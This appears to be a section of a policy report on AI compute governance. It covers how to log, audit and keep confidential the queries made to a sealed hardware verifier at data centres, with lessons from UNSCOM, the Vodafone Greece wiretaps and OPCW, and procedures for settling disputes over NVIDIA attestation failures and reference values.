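The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a confidentiality policy that offers a useful standard for misuse. The OPCW may request only the information it needs for its duties, and member states may use what it passes on only in connection with the Convention (OPCW, 2006). By that standard, a query is misuse if the asker didn't need the information for the stated purpose. It is also misuse to later use the answer to a proper query for something else.

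Fishing is harder to recognize because each query looks normal. Suppose an official at the export authority wants to find out where a start-up rents its computing. The official adds the start-up to the list of prohibited users, then sends each of the country's 40 operators one ordinary query asking whether any of its tenants are on the list. One operator says yes, and the official deletes the start-up's name from the list.

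| Misuse | Trace it leaves | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A query outside its stated purpose | A log entry without a genuine case behind it | An auditor who can read the case files |
| Fishing across operators | The same name or question in many operators' entries | An auditor who can compare all the operators |
| Passing an answer to a competitor or an intelligence service | At most a record of who opened the answer; perhaps emails or copied files | Investigators, journalists, or the operator when a rival reacts |
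| An outsider taking over the query interface | Entries that no official recognizes, or no entry at all | The official whose key the outsider used; whoever monitors the verifier's network traffic |

A query log is weakest against leaks. If a run at North reaches the warning level, a dozen people at the regulator may be authorized to read the alert, and any of them could mention it to a competitor. Recording who opened the alert narrows the list of suspects. Putting a different number on each copy helps investigators trace a leaked copy, but doesn't help if someone repeated the contents over the phone.

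### A query from request to audit

On April 10, an official at the export authority wants to know whether a newly listed company rents chips at North. The request lists the official, the legal power, the case number, the exact question, the sites and dates, and the recipient of the answer. A superior signs to approve it, and unusual questions need the joint authorization described earlier.

The request also includes hashes of the document that opened the case and the current list of prohibited users. Without these hashes, an official could write a plausible case file months later, when an auditor asked for one, or change the list for a query and quietly restore the old one afterward.

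The verifier writes each request into an append-only log and waits for a signed receipt before it answers. It also logs refused requests, because a series of refusals may mean that someone is trying to find out which requests the verifier will answer.

The log is a hash tree, like the one for raw evidence, but it keeps growing. Suppose it has four entries and the root R4. It then gains two more entries, whose joint hash is h56. The new root is

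R6 = H(R4, h56).

A witness is an outside body that checks the log without reading its entries. It has kept R4, the root hash of the first four entries, since its last check. The log's keeper sends it h56, the hash covering entries five and six, and the witness combines the two to calculate R6, the root hash of all six entries. If the keeper has changed or removed any of the first four entries, the log's actual root won't match the witness's result.

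A dishonest keeper could instead maintain two versions of the log, both correct extensions of R4, and leave the April 10 query out of the version it shows the operator. To prevent this, each witness signs only extensions of the last root it signed. Suppose there are five witnesses, and operators and auditors accept a root only if four have signed it. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If three signatures were enough, a single dishonest witness could make two versions possible. However, requiring four signatures means that the log stops when two witnesses are offline. Witnesses could include a treaty body, a court, a university, an association of operators and each of two rival states.

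The two-site operator sees most requests immediately. Lawmakers may want to delay notice when a query concerns a tenant whom the operator might warn. If so, they should set the length of the delay in advance and have the verifier send the notice automatically when it ends, because an agency responsible for sending it could forget or decline. Only a court should be able to extend the delay, and any extension should also be logged.

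The delay in notifying the operator also has to fit the retention schedule. For example, the authority might ask on April 10 about work done in March, when the verifier keeps the minute-by-minute readings for March only until June 29. If the delay is 90 days, the operator gets the notice on July 9, after the verifier has made the readings unreadable, and can't use them to contest the answer. A 60-day delay would leave it 20 days to use them. Keeping the readings longer for every secret query isn't a good alternative, because the operator would notice that the usual deletion statements hadn't arrived.

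An auditor draws a random sample of log entries and compares them with the case files. The auditor checks that each case existed before the query, that the question was relevant to it, and that the agency used the answer only for that case. Suppose a country's agencies make 1,000 unscheduled queries a year, of which 20 are improper. A sample of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. If only one query were improper, the chance of including it would be 10%.

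Random checks are therefore better at catching repeated misuse than a single favor for a friend. The auditor should also check entries that look suspicious, such as a query about an official's former employer, a name removed from the list soon after it was added, or a case in which the agency did nothing with the answer. Scheduled checks need no case file, so the auditor need only confirm that they ran as programmed.

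### Keeping the log confidential

The query log shows who is under suspicion, so it can be more sensitive than the answers. A smuggler who learned of the April 10 query would know to move the chips. An innocent tenant could lose customers who heard that an export authority had asked about it.

The verifier should encrypt each entry so that only the auditor and the operator concerned can open it, and the operator only once its notice is due. Witnesses and the public need only hashes, but these still reveal the number of entries. If the log usually grows by one entry a day and grows by two on April 10, a witness can tell that someone has made an unscheduled query. The verifier can hide this by adding one entry of fixed length every 15 minutes, using a blank entry when there is no query to log. The log then grows by 96 entries every day, and an isolated query waits at most 15 minutes to be logged.

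The auditor's key is a tempting target because it opens every entry. One precaution is to split the key between two bodies. Another is to let a sealed program search the full log for patterns, such as the same company name in queries to many operators, and give the auditor only the matching entries and the random sample.

Publishing statistics about queries also requires care. If a country has only one operator, and that operator has only one foreign tenant, even an annual count of unscheduled queries about prohibited users could cast suspicion on that tenant.

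### Why a signed report doesn't show who asked

NVIDIA's signed inventory reports from Fleet Intelligence prove that a file is authentic. They contain no proof of who wanted the information or why.

The signatures use a format from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's checking tool normally looks for each signature in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not removed. NVIDIA doesn't publish its report signatures in such a log, so anyone checking a report has to turn off that step with an option whose name begins with "insecure". NVIDIA calls the name misleading and says verification without the log remains "cryptographically sound for our threat model". It doesn't describe the threat model or give any other reason for keeping the signatures out of the log.

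NVIDIA's reasoning holds if the only concern is that someone might alter a report. A transparency log addresses a different concern, that someone could create a signature and then hide it. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains this benefit in the documentation for AICR, another NVIDIA product, which logs its signatures by default. NVIDIA may have a good reason to treat inventory reports differently, since public log entries could show when customers were preparing for audits.

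Publishing the signatures would still leave most of an auditor's questions about misuse unanswered.

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered this report since NVIDIA signed it? | NVIDIA's signature |
| Did the signature exist by a particular date? | A public log of signatures |
| Did NVIDIA sign other reports that the auditor hasn't seen? | A public log, if every signature has to go into it |
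| Who asked for the data, and under what legal power? | A query log |
| Was the stated purpose genuine? | A query log and the case file |
| Who passed the answer to a competitor? | An investigation |

An authority with its own access key could skip the signed report and read the data directly. NVIDIA's release notes mention no log that would show customers each such query, though the company may well keep one internally. A log can also miss the actions of people who control a system. In one minor case from the notes, an alert's timeline did not show that someone had muted the alert by hand, a bug NVIDIA fixed in version 1.2.

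The two-site operator should therefore not give an authority a key to Fleet Intelligence. If every query has to go through the sealed verifier, the operator doesn't depend on NVIDIA for a record of what the authority asked.

### Inspections and intelligence gathering in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. Their sources were in the office of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan.

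According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the US government acknowledged installing equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages, but said that UNSCOM had asked for it and that UN resolutions called for such help. The United States reportedly gave UNSCOM's leaders the material relevant to their work and kept the rest. US officials blamed Iraq for this, arguing that the same institutions guarded both the banned weapons and the regime.

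A query log would have recorded a proper request from UNSCOM and a relevant answer. The alleged misuse involved information beyond that answer, which the United States had because it ran the equipment and saw everything it picked up. This is a strong argument for having a sealed program read the raw evidence at North and South, even when the state offering to read it has a legitimate role in the scheme.

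In March, The Washington Post made a more serious allegation. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the newspaper reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas allegedly intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The newspaper cited unnamed US officials. The White House and State Department refused to comment directly, while Annan and the current and former heads of UNSCOM denied any knowledge of the operation. RFE/RL reported that Annan said at one point that there was no evidence for the broader allegations against UNSCOM, only rumors.

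Journalists made these spying allegations public, and neither UNSCOM nor Iraq had an audit record that could settle them. Inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, so the allegations didn't end the inspections, but they made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports in January and February 1999 might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, announced that February that he wouldn't seek another term, although he had faced criticism in the Security Council before the allegations.

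The remedy was to replace UNSCOM with an organization that had different rules. A UN panel under Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors, and that nobody use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions. The plan for UNSCOM's successor (United Nations, 2000) adopted the one-way rule, which Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* connects to the 1999 allegations. Most inspectors would be UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. Only the chairman and one office would accept intelligence from governments, and staff would see information in the central database only if they needed it.

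These rules make it harder for an inspector to serve two employers. They would not have stopped the hidden antennas, because in that account nobody at UNSCOM passed anything on. Before any meter or server supplied by a foreign government goes into North or South, the operator's engineers should open it and check for hidden antennas.

Amorim's panel also suggested a body that could consider Iraq's complaints about how inspectors behaved. The successor's board of commissioners was to review and advise, and the plan doesn't list handling complaints among the board's duties. An operator needs somewhere to take complaints because it may be the first to notice a visitor or device doing something outside the agreement.

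### Wiretaps at Vodafone Greece

In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges that let police tap calls with legal authorization. They used hidden software to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. Because they bypassed the normal procedure for ordering a wiretap, their wiretaps didn't appear in its records. The software went unnoticed until it interfered with text messages. Vodafone then found it and removed it before investigators could study it in operation. A Greek regulator later fined the company.

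An intruder who controlled the verifier at North could likewise get answers without creating log entries. The witnesses would not notice, because they can check only what is in the log. The operator needs a separate count of answers, which its own network equipment could provide by recording each message that leaves the verifier. If 14 answers leave in April and the log accounts for 13, someone has bypassed the log. The verifier should send answers only through that equipment and in messages of fixed size, because otherwise an intruder could hide an extra answer inside a legitimate one.

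Such a mismatch should start an evidence hold before anyone repairs the system, because removing malicious software immediately can destroy the evidence of who installed it. The operator could disconnect the verifier from outside networks and preserve a copy of its memory, and the key-holding bodies would decide who may examine the copy.

### Breach investigations at the OPCW

The OPCW has a standing procedure for leaks, and its policy (OPCW, 2019) treats any unauthorized disclosure as a breach, whatever the motive or consequences. Breaking the handling rules is also a violation if it creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if no information is disclosed. An operator would benefit from the same definition because it could rarely prove that it lost a customer because of a leak.

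The organization's director-general must investigate any member state's allegation and immediately give written notice to the states and staff involved. Staff under suspicion can lose access to certain information during the investigation. If the investigation takes more than three months, the director-general should report on progress and explain the delay. The full final report is for those directly involved, but any member state can request a version without the confidential details. If the investigation finds no breach, the report has to clear the accused.

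An internal oversight office audits the confidentiality system separately from the units that run it, but the director-general supervises both. In a hardware verification scheme, the head of the agency might misuse queries, so the auditor should answer to a court or a legislature instead.

The OPCW used this procedure after a document about an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on an outside group's website in May 2019. The investigation ran from July 2019 to February 2020. The outside investigators interviewed 29 people and examined email records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how one inspector engaged university professors, without authorization, to study two gas cylinders from the scene. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but a forensic examination found files in the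 organization's highest secrecy class. He also used a personal email account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who didn't need to see it. A second inspector continued to discuss secret details of the case with staff after leaving the organization.

The report found that both men, who had refused to cooperate, had committed serious breaches. Even with the leaked document and the USB drive, the investigators didn't have enough evidence that either man had sent the document to the website. A leak of a verifier's answer would be harder to trace, because a person can remember a yes or no without copying anything.

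The organization responded with compulsory training, yearly signed statements from staff and a review of its rules. It can punish former employees only with a written reprimand, a ban on re-employment and the loss of financial or other entitlements. It can waive a person's immunity from prosecution, but only if a serious breach caused damage and it has established that the person was responsible. These penalties may deter someone who wants to keep working in arms control, but they are unlikely to deter an official whom a competitor offers millions for advance notice of a training run. States would therefore need criminal penalties of their own.

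The case also shows how a secrecy rule can conflict with dissent. Both inspectors disputed the OPCW's handling of the Douma evidence, while the OPCW said they had relied on incomplete information. According to *'Highly Protected'*, a Transcend Media Service article sympathetic to the inspectors, an international labor tribunal later awarded one of them damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision against him. Whoever was right about Douma, an official who believes colleagues are misusing a verifier needs a lawful way to report it. The scheme could let staff take secret material to the auditor without their superiors' permission.

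The OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission for disputes that an investigation doesn't resolve. Its 20 members serve in a personal capacity. According to the OPCW, the commission can consider disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organization, as well as disputes between states that choose to use it. It first tries to mediate, and if that fails, it issues a report with nonbinding recommendations. Two states can agree in advance to accept a binding decision, but the rules don't provide for one when a state's complaint is against the organization.

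The procedure also makes a company depend on its government to bring the case, which would leave the two-site operator in a poor position if that government had made the improper query. National law should let the operator complain directly to the auditor, and let a court order the agency to delete the answer, exclude it from other cases and compensate the operator for its losses.

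## Settling disputes over the verifier or its reference values

A verifier can give a wrong answer even to a proper query. Suppose it reports that too many chips at North have failed their firmware check, and the operator replies that the chips are sound and that the verifier or its list of approved values is wrong. NVIDIA currently settles such disputes about its own chips. Its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists 44 errors that one of its tools can report, and for many of them the last remedy is to contact the company through a GitHub page, where anyone can read what users post. A regulated operator needs a more private way to appeal, with the decision made by someone other than the company whose product is in question.

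### Where reference values come from

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in Reference Integrity Manifests, which are signed files of expected hashes. The values cover the GPU's hardware settings, firmware, state at startup and some settings that can change while it runs. NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds a driver or a VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the manifests describes the company's online store as the single authoritative source of manifests for all its GPUs.

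Whoever publishes such a list can decide which devices pass without touching the devices themselves. If NVIDIA publishes no manifest for a version, the verifier has nothing to compare the measurements with. If it revokes the certificate behind a manifest, devices that used to pass will fail until the operator installs a different version. If it added the hash of altered firmware, devices running that firmware would pass. NVIDIA may have good reasons to withdraw a version, such as a security flaw, but a government could also pressure it to do so.

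The publisher also controls access to its verification services. NVIDIA announced that from August 15, 2025, its manifest, certificate-status and attestation services would require a key from an NVIDIA account. A regulator that lost its account could still use manifests it had saved, because it could check their signatures offline, but it couldn't get manifests for new releases or find out which certificates NVIDIA had revoked.

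The manifest entries have generic numbered names and no explanation of what each value measures, so an operator that learns of a mismatch in record 9 can't tell which component changed. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. According to a reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The developer also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but nobody answered before the thread closed.

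A regulator may therefore have reason to contest a pass, and an operator to contest a failure, so either should be able to start a dispute.

### What a failure can mean

A single "fail" can have at least six causes. NVIDIA reports the signature, certificates, manifests and measurements in separate fields, which helps distinguish some of these causes.

| Cause | What the result may show | What would confirm it |
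|---|---|---|
| Outdated or missing reference value | No manifest found, or one for the wrong version | A pass with the correct manifest |
| Legitimate change to firmware or hardware | A valid signature, but a measurement that doesn't match | A release note or repair record, then a pass with corrected values |
| Temporary fault | A timeout or a damaged report | A pass on a second test with nothing changed |
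| Revoked or compromised key | A revoked certificate; possibly nothing if the key was stolen | The issuer's records; one key answering from two places |
| Defective verifier | Any of these errors | A different result from another verifier using the same evidence |
| Tampering | A valid signature, but a measurement that doesn't match | Examination of the device |

Tampering and a legitimate change can look identical. This has happened with NVIDIA's own repairs to some Hopper GPUs, the family that includes the H100. When a memory channel is faulty, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable it so the customer can keep using the chip. The repair changes the chip's measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 may reject a repaired chip, but a newer driver solves the problem.

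Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes another known failure, a mismatch in record 9 that Google and NVIDIA are still working to fix. Customers can get around it by stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again, but not by rebooting from inside the machine.

These remedies can destroy evidence. A full restart may clear malicious code from memory, and a new driver replaces the one in dispute. If a mismatch persists on supported software, NVIDIA advises the user to stop using the system and find one that passes. That protects a customer's data, but in a regulatory dispute it could remove the device that inspectors need to examine.

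An honest device fails verification if the issuer revokes its certificate, and someone with a stolen key can make an altered device pass. Researchers have published attacks on the hardware that protects such keys, and Gloria Z expects key extraction to be comparatively easy for a state with physical access to the chips. An issuer can also put a certificate on hold, suspending it with the option to restore it later. NVIDIA's results include a warning for this case, and a regulator should treat the device as unresolved until the issuer decides whether to restore the certificate.

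When NVIDIA's remote service breaks down or can't find a manifest, it returns an error code and an empty result. The regulator should record this as "no result" rather than a failure, and allow a few days for another attempt. It shouldn't wait indefinitely, because an operator could produce the same error by blocking the connection.

### How a genuine report can fail

With NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a key change can make a genuine document look forged. Suppose the operator gives an auditor an inventory report in April, signed with NVIDIA's key. In May, NVIDIA discovers that the key has been stolen, replaces it, and notifies its customers. In June, the auditor downloads NVIDIA's public key to check the report. The check fails because NVIDIA provides only its latest key, which doesn't match the April signature.

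NVIDIA tells customers to download a newly signed copy of the report, fetch the new public key, repeat the check, and send the new copy to everyone who relies on the report. If a recipient's check fails, NVIDIA advises them to ask the customer for a new copy before concluding that the report is forged. The auditor therefore depends on the operator to supply the new copy, but doesn't have to trust the operator, because NVIDIA signs the copy.

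The auditor should then compare the two spreadsheets. Since NVIDIA designed the service to reproduce reports exactly, identical spreadsheets would show that the April report was genuine. If they differed, the auditor would still have to find out whether someone had forged the April report or NVIDIA no longer had all the original data.

An auditor who had saved the old public key would have seen the check pass in June. But NVIDIA expects to change keys only after a compromise, so that result would prove little without an outside timestamp from before the theft.

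The auditor's software can also cause a signature check to fail. NVIDIA's signatures require version 3.0.0 or later of Cosign, the free tool that checks them. Earlier versions reject the signatures even when the report and the key are sound.

### Twenty-five false failures a day

Suppose the sealed verifier at North and South checks every device daily, the same schedule that NVIDIA uses in Fleet Intelligence, and that 0.1% of checks on sound devices fail by accident. The expected number of false failures is

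24,576 × 0.001 ≈ 25 a day,

or about 9,000 a year. If ten other devices really had altered firmware and failed every day, the verifier would report about 35 failures, and roughly 70% of them would be false. A regulator that opened an investigation after each failure would spend most of its time on honest mistakes, and each investigation would expose more of the operator's business.

Repeating the test removes most of these errors if they occur independently. A sound device would then have a one-in-a-million chance of failing both tests, and such a double failure would happen about once every 41 days across both sites. The ten altered devices would fail again.

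Repeating the check doesn't help when the cause is lasting. For example, a chip with repaired memory fails every time until the driver changes. The pattern of failures is a better guide to the cause. Accidental failures affect different chips each day, a memory repair makes the same chips fail each time, and an update makes every chip that has it fail at once if NVIDIA hasn't yet published the manifest.

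The operator claims that firmware matches on at least 99% of devices, so up to 245 devices can fail without disproving the claim. The verifier can retest 25 devices on site without reporting them to the regulator.

### A dispute at North

Suppose that 325 devices across the two sites, most of them at North, fail the check on September 1. Only 98.7% of the operator's devices match, so the claim fails and the operator objects. A dispute procedure should begin with the tests that reveal the least and finish within the 90-day evidence hold.

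| Step | Deadline | What leaves the site |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Immediately | Notice of the dispute |
| Repeat the test with new nonces | 24 hours | Whether the claim still fails |
| Run a second verifier | Day 7 | Whether the two verifiers agree |
| Trace the reference value | Day 21 | The driver and VBIOS versions in dispute |
| Examine sampled hardware | Day 60 | How many sampled devices were altered |
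| Panel decides | Day 80 | The decision and its reasons, without confidential details |

The failed answer automatically starts a hold on the evidence. The verifier keeps the signed reports, nonces, manifests, certificate-status replies and a record of its own software version. It needs its own copies of the manifests and replies because NVIDIA may change what it publishes during the dispute. The operator must not restart, update or move the 325 devices until the repeat test is over.

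**Repeating the test.** The verifier sends a new nonce to each of the 325 devices. Suppose 25 now pass, about the number of accidental failures expected across both sites. The other 300 fail again, all at North and all in the same record. The match rate is now 98.8%, so the claim still fails. The verifier keeps the original reports from the 25 devices that passed, because a pass shows only a device's state at the second test.

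The verifier then chooses 30 of the 300 at random to remain unchanged, and the operator can repair the rest. If someone had tampered with a tenth of the 300, the 30 would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one tampered device.

**Running a second verifier.** A different team should have written the second verifier without using the first one's code. Google Cloud offers a tool that can save a GPU's evidence and check it later against the original nonce, an arrangement that lets two verifiers check exactly the same evidence. The second one can run in its own trusted execution environment at North, so the evidence never leaves the building.

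If the two verifiers give different results, the regulator should suspend the failing result while reviewers find the defect. The reviewers can test both verifiers on devices known to be sound and on devices they have deliberately altered.

Agreement between two verifiers doesn't show that their result is right, because both may use the same faulty reference value. Intel (2026) offers a local verifier that checks GPU evidence itself but still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. Certificates can also expire between the original check and a recheck. In Intel's example result, the GPU's certificate lasts until 9999, but the certificates for the driver and VBIOS manifests expire in late 2027. A verifier rechecking this evidence in 2028 should test whether the certificates were valid on the date of the original check.

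Suppose both verifiers find the same mismatch with the reference value at North. NVIDIA then has until day 21 to identify the release the manifest describes, show when it published the manifest, and state whether any approved repair could change the record. An append-only log of manifests would show whether anyone had added or replaced one after the dispute began.

If the 300 chips have an old driver, NVIDIA's advisory about repaired memory may explain the failures. NVIDIA suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the cause is harmless. In a dispute, though, the advisory proves only that an unaltered chip could fail this way. An operator that had altered 300 chips could keep an old driver on them so that the failures looked harmless.

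Two more checks would help. First, the diagnostic records should list the same 300 chips that failed, preferably in a copy that the operator doesn't control. The sealed verifier can compare the records with the failed chips and report only how many match. Second, the 270 chips that the operator may now update should pass with the new driver. If all 300 match and all 270 pass, the dispute can end by day 21. The regulator will have learned which driver was involved, but not which tenant was using the chips.

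Where possible, reviewers should also rebuild the firmware from its source code. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. If the hashes match, the approved file came from the code the reviewers read. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual, and that a common substitute is a trusted build service that certifies which code produced a file. NVIDIA could keep its source code secret by letting reviewers compile it in a closed room and leave with only a yes or no. Rebuilding the firmware wouldn't cover measurements of a chip's physical settings, which reviewers would have to compare with measurements from chips that both sides accept as sound.

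### Examining the hardware

If 40 of the 300 chips don't appear in any repair record, the inspectors need to examine hardware. They can begin with any of the 40 that are among the 30 unchanged devices. They also need a random sample from both sites to find out whether the problem extends to the rest of North and South.

Suppose 1% of all the devices have been altered. The chance that a random device is sound is 0.99, and the chance that n random devices are all sound is about 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

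n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The inspectors therefore need to examine 299 devices, about 1.2% of the total. If they find no altered devices, they have good evidence that fewer than 1% are altered, but they can't conclude that none are. If only 25 devices across the two sites were altered, the same sample would have about a 26% chance of including at least one. The calculation also assumes that the examination always recognizes an altered chip. If it recognized only half of them, the inspectors would need to examine 598 devices.

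Baker and colleagues assume an H100 costs $30,000, so replacing 299 chips after a destructive examination would cost about $9 million. A regulator concerned only with large training runs could examine fewer chips. If 5% of the devices have been altered, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered device and would cost about $1.8 million to replace. That sample may be enough for the 10^26 rule, since 5% of the operator's chips would need 942 days at peak to reach the limit.

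Neither side should choose the sample alone. The operator and the regulator can each commit to a secret random number before either number is revealed, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The sum of the two numbers determines which devices the inspectors take.

Cutting the power clears the GPU's working memory, so the inspectors don't receive a tenant's data with the chip. The firmware remains in permanent storage, where they can examine it. The inspectors should work at North if they can, and report only how many devices were altered and how.

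### The panel, the operator's status and the burden of proof

If the examination doesn't settle the dispute, it goes to a panel of three. The operator and the regulator each choose one member, and those two choose the chair. Nobody who works for the chip maker or the verifier's developer should serve. The panel needs the power to make binding decisions, which the chemical-weapons confidentiality commission lacks. It should read the results of the earlier tests first, and look at raw evidence only on site and with the approval of two key-holding bodies. If it finds an error in a manifest or a verifier, it should publish the correction, because other operators may be failing for the same reason, but it should not name the operator in the dispute.

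During the dispute, the operator should be listed as "disputed" rather than "failed" and allowed to keep working. Otherwise, a missing manifest could shut down a data center. But letting operators keep working would give a cheating operator a reason to prolong the dispute, so the disputed chips should count toward the compute limit as if they were running at peak.

This matters little for 300 chips, which could perform at most 2.1 × 10^24 operations in 80 days, or about 2% of the limit. But if every chip at North were in dispute, a run there could pass 10^26 operations in 71 days, before the panel's deadline. The regulator could then require an earlier decision or bar large training runs at North until the panel had finished. If the concern is model theft, the operator should isolate even a single disputed device immediately.

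The regulator should have to prove a violation, since it is seeking the penalty. A single failed check isn't enough proof when 25 devices with nothing wrong with them may fail every day. But once a device has failed again, two independent verifiers agree, and NVIDIA has traced the reference value to a genuine release, the operator should have to explain the mismatch. It controls the building and employs the people who maintain the chips, so it is best able to do so.

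Missing evidence should count against whoever was responsible for keeping it. If the operator restarts a device that it had to leave unchanged, the panel can assume that the lost evidence would have shown a violation. If NVIDIA can't say which release a reference value came from, the panel should not treat a mismatch with that value as proof of a violation.

The operator also needs to see the evidence against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors give the inspected state their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing, and the final report includes any comments the state makes. The two-site operator should likewise receive the failed results for its own devices, including the numbers of the mismatched records. An older version of NVIDIA's remote results could list those records with the measured and expected values, but the field list for version 3.0 omits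 them, so the sealed verifier should keep the full comparison itself.

### Split samples and shared equipment

Chemical weapons inspectors prepare for disputes by dividing each sample into eight portions when they collect it, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*. The inspected state gets one, the inspectors use two for analysis on site, and they set aside the other five in case they need outside analysis, which at least two independent laboratories would perform. The laboratories also take annual proficiency tests. Reviewers could similarly test verifiers on devices whose condition the reviewers already know.

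According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the laboratories also work under strict confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW doesn't publicly disclose which ones contribute to a particular activity. This makes it harder to put pressure on them.

A signed hardware report is easier to share among verifiers than a soil sample because every copy is identical. But every copy also contains the operator's secrets, so it is better for verifiers to examine the report where it is kept than to receive copies.

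The OPCW's reference values depend less on a single party than NVIDIA's do. Its own laboratory and the designated laboratories produce data on known chemicals, outside experts validate the data, and the Executive Council, a body of member states, approves each addition. A treaty on AI hardware could adopt a similar system for manifests. But the OPCW updates its database once a year, and security patches need new manifests sooner than that. Two technical reviewers could provisionally approve an urgent manifest, and the treaty body could object later.

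The OPCW considers impurities and false positives the biggest challenge in this work, because a wrong result can have serious political consequences. It also acknowledges that some companies require a restricted analysis to protect their trade secrets, which can keep chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. A hardware verifier that outputs only "fail" creates the same difficulty, so someone must be able to see the full comparison in a dispute.

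Inspectors can't divide a chip into eight equivalent parts, so research on verifying nuclear warheads offers a better model for equipment. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead, but a full radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design, so the measuring device shows only a yes or no. The inspector worries that the host has rigged the device to show a yes, and the host worries that the device secretly stores the measurement. The United Kingdom and Norway began studying this problem together in 2007 and jointly designed such a device so that both sides would understand how it worked.

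Even if the inspector and host design a measuring device together, a finished unit may not match the design. Researchers therefore propose making several identical units and letting the inspector choose at random which one to use on a warhead and which to take apart. The host keeps the unit that measured the warhead, since it may contain secrets.

Two states could do the same with verifiers for North and South. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspector picks one to use and four to dismantle. If the host has rigged two, the cheating works only if the inspector uses one of them and doesn't dismantle the other. The chance of that is 2/10 × 5/9, or about 11%, and the host can't improve its odds by rigging a different number. The states could lower the chance by making more units and dismantling a larger share. As with hardware samples, the method works only if dismantling a unit reveals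 the rigging.

### When states trust no common chip maker

Suppose one state uses accelerators from its own national manufacturer, and a rival state has to verify them. A valid signature may not prove that a genuine chip produced the report. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a hardware key can produce a valid report with any measurements, without having the chip. The manufacturer could secretly certify extra keys for its government, and a second verifier would also accept the false reports because their signatures would be valid.

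Dismantling chips might not expose this either, because the extra keys could be on an ordinary computer elsewhere. Inspectors could instead pick 299 installed chips at random, disconnect each one from the network and have it sign a new challenge with its registered key. If 1% of the chips didn't hold their registered keys, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This test interrupts work but doesn't destroy the chips. A manufacturer could defeat it by putting the same key in a chip and in a computer elsewhere.

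The most promising long-term answer is security hardware that both sides can inspect. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which produce open designs for security chips, some of them already in commercial products. Each state could manufacture its own chip, and both chips would have to sign every report, as with the paired guarantee processors in the flexHEG proposal. Neither manufacturer could then forge a result alone. Open designs don't reveal what happens in the factories, so the states would still have to examine finished chips. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip, so the manufacturer doesn't have to install one. Someone still has to register which key belongs to which chip.

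Rival states can also collect evidence outside the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) reviews the main options and argues that several largely independent methods together provide more assurance than any one alone.

| Evidence from outside the chip | What it could settle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps that both sides have vetted | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Encryption and very high data rates; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
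| Re-running samples of work on trusted chips | Whether a declared result is genuine | Different hardware may not reproduce results exactly |
| Power, heat and electromagnetic sensors | Whether a site did far more work than declared | Wide margins of error, and operators may fake the signals |
| Tracking sampled chips from factory to destruction | Whether many chips have disappeared | Chips already in circulation are hard to trace |

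These methods can show that a national manufacturer's reports are badly wrong, but they can't resolve a disagreement over one firmware hash. They also reveal more information, so a sealed program should read the sensors and network taps and release only a verdict.

A panel with one member from each state and a neutral chair could still be unable to decide, particularly if one side refused to let inspectors examine its chips. The treaty should specify what happens then. If the disputed chips were still counted as running at peak speed, an operator with all 24,576 of its chips in dispute would use up an allowance of 10^26 operations in 47 days, so its government would have a reason to let the inspectors in.
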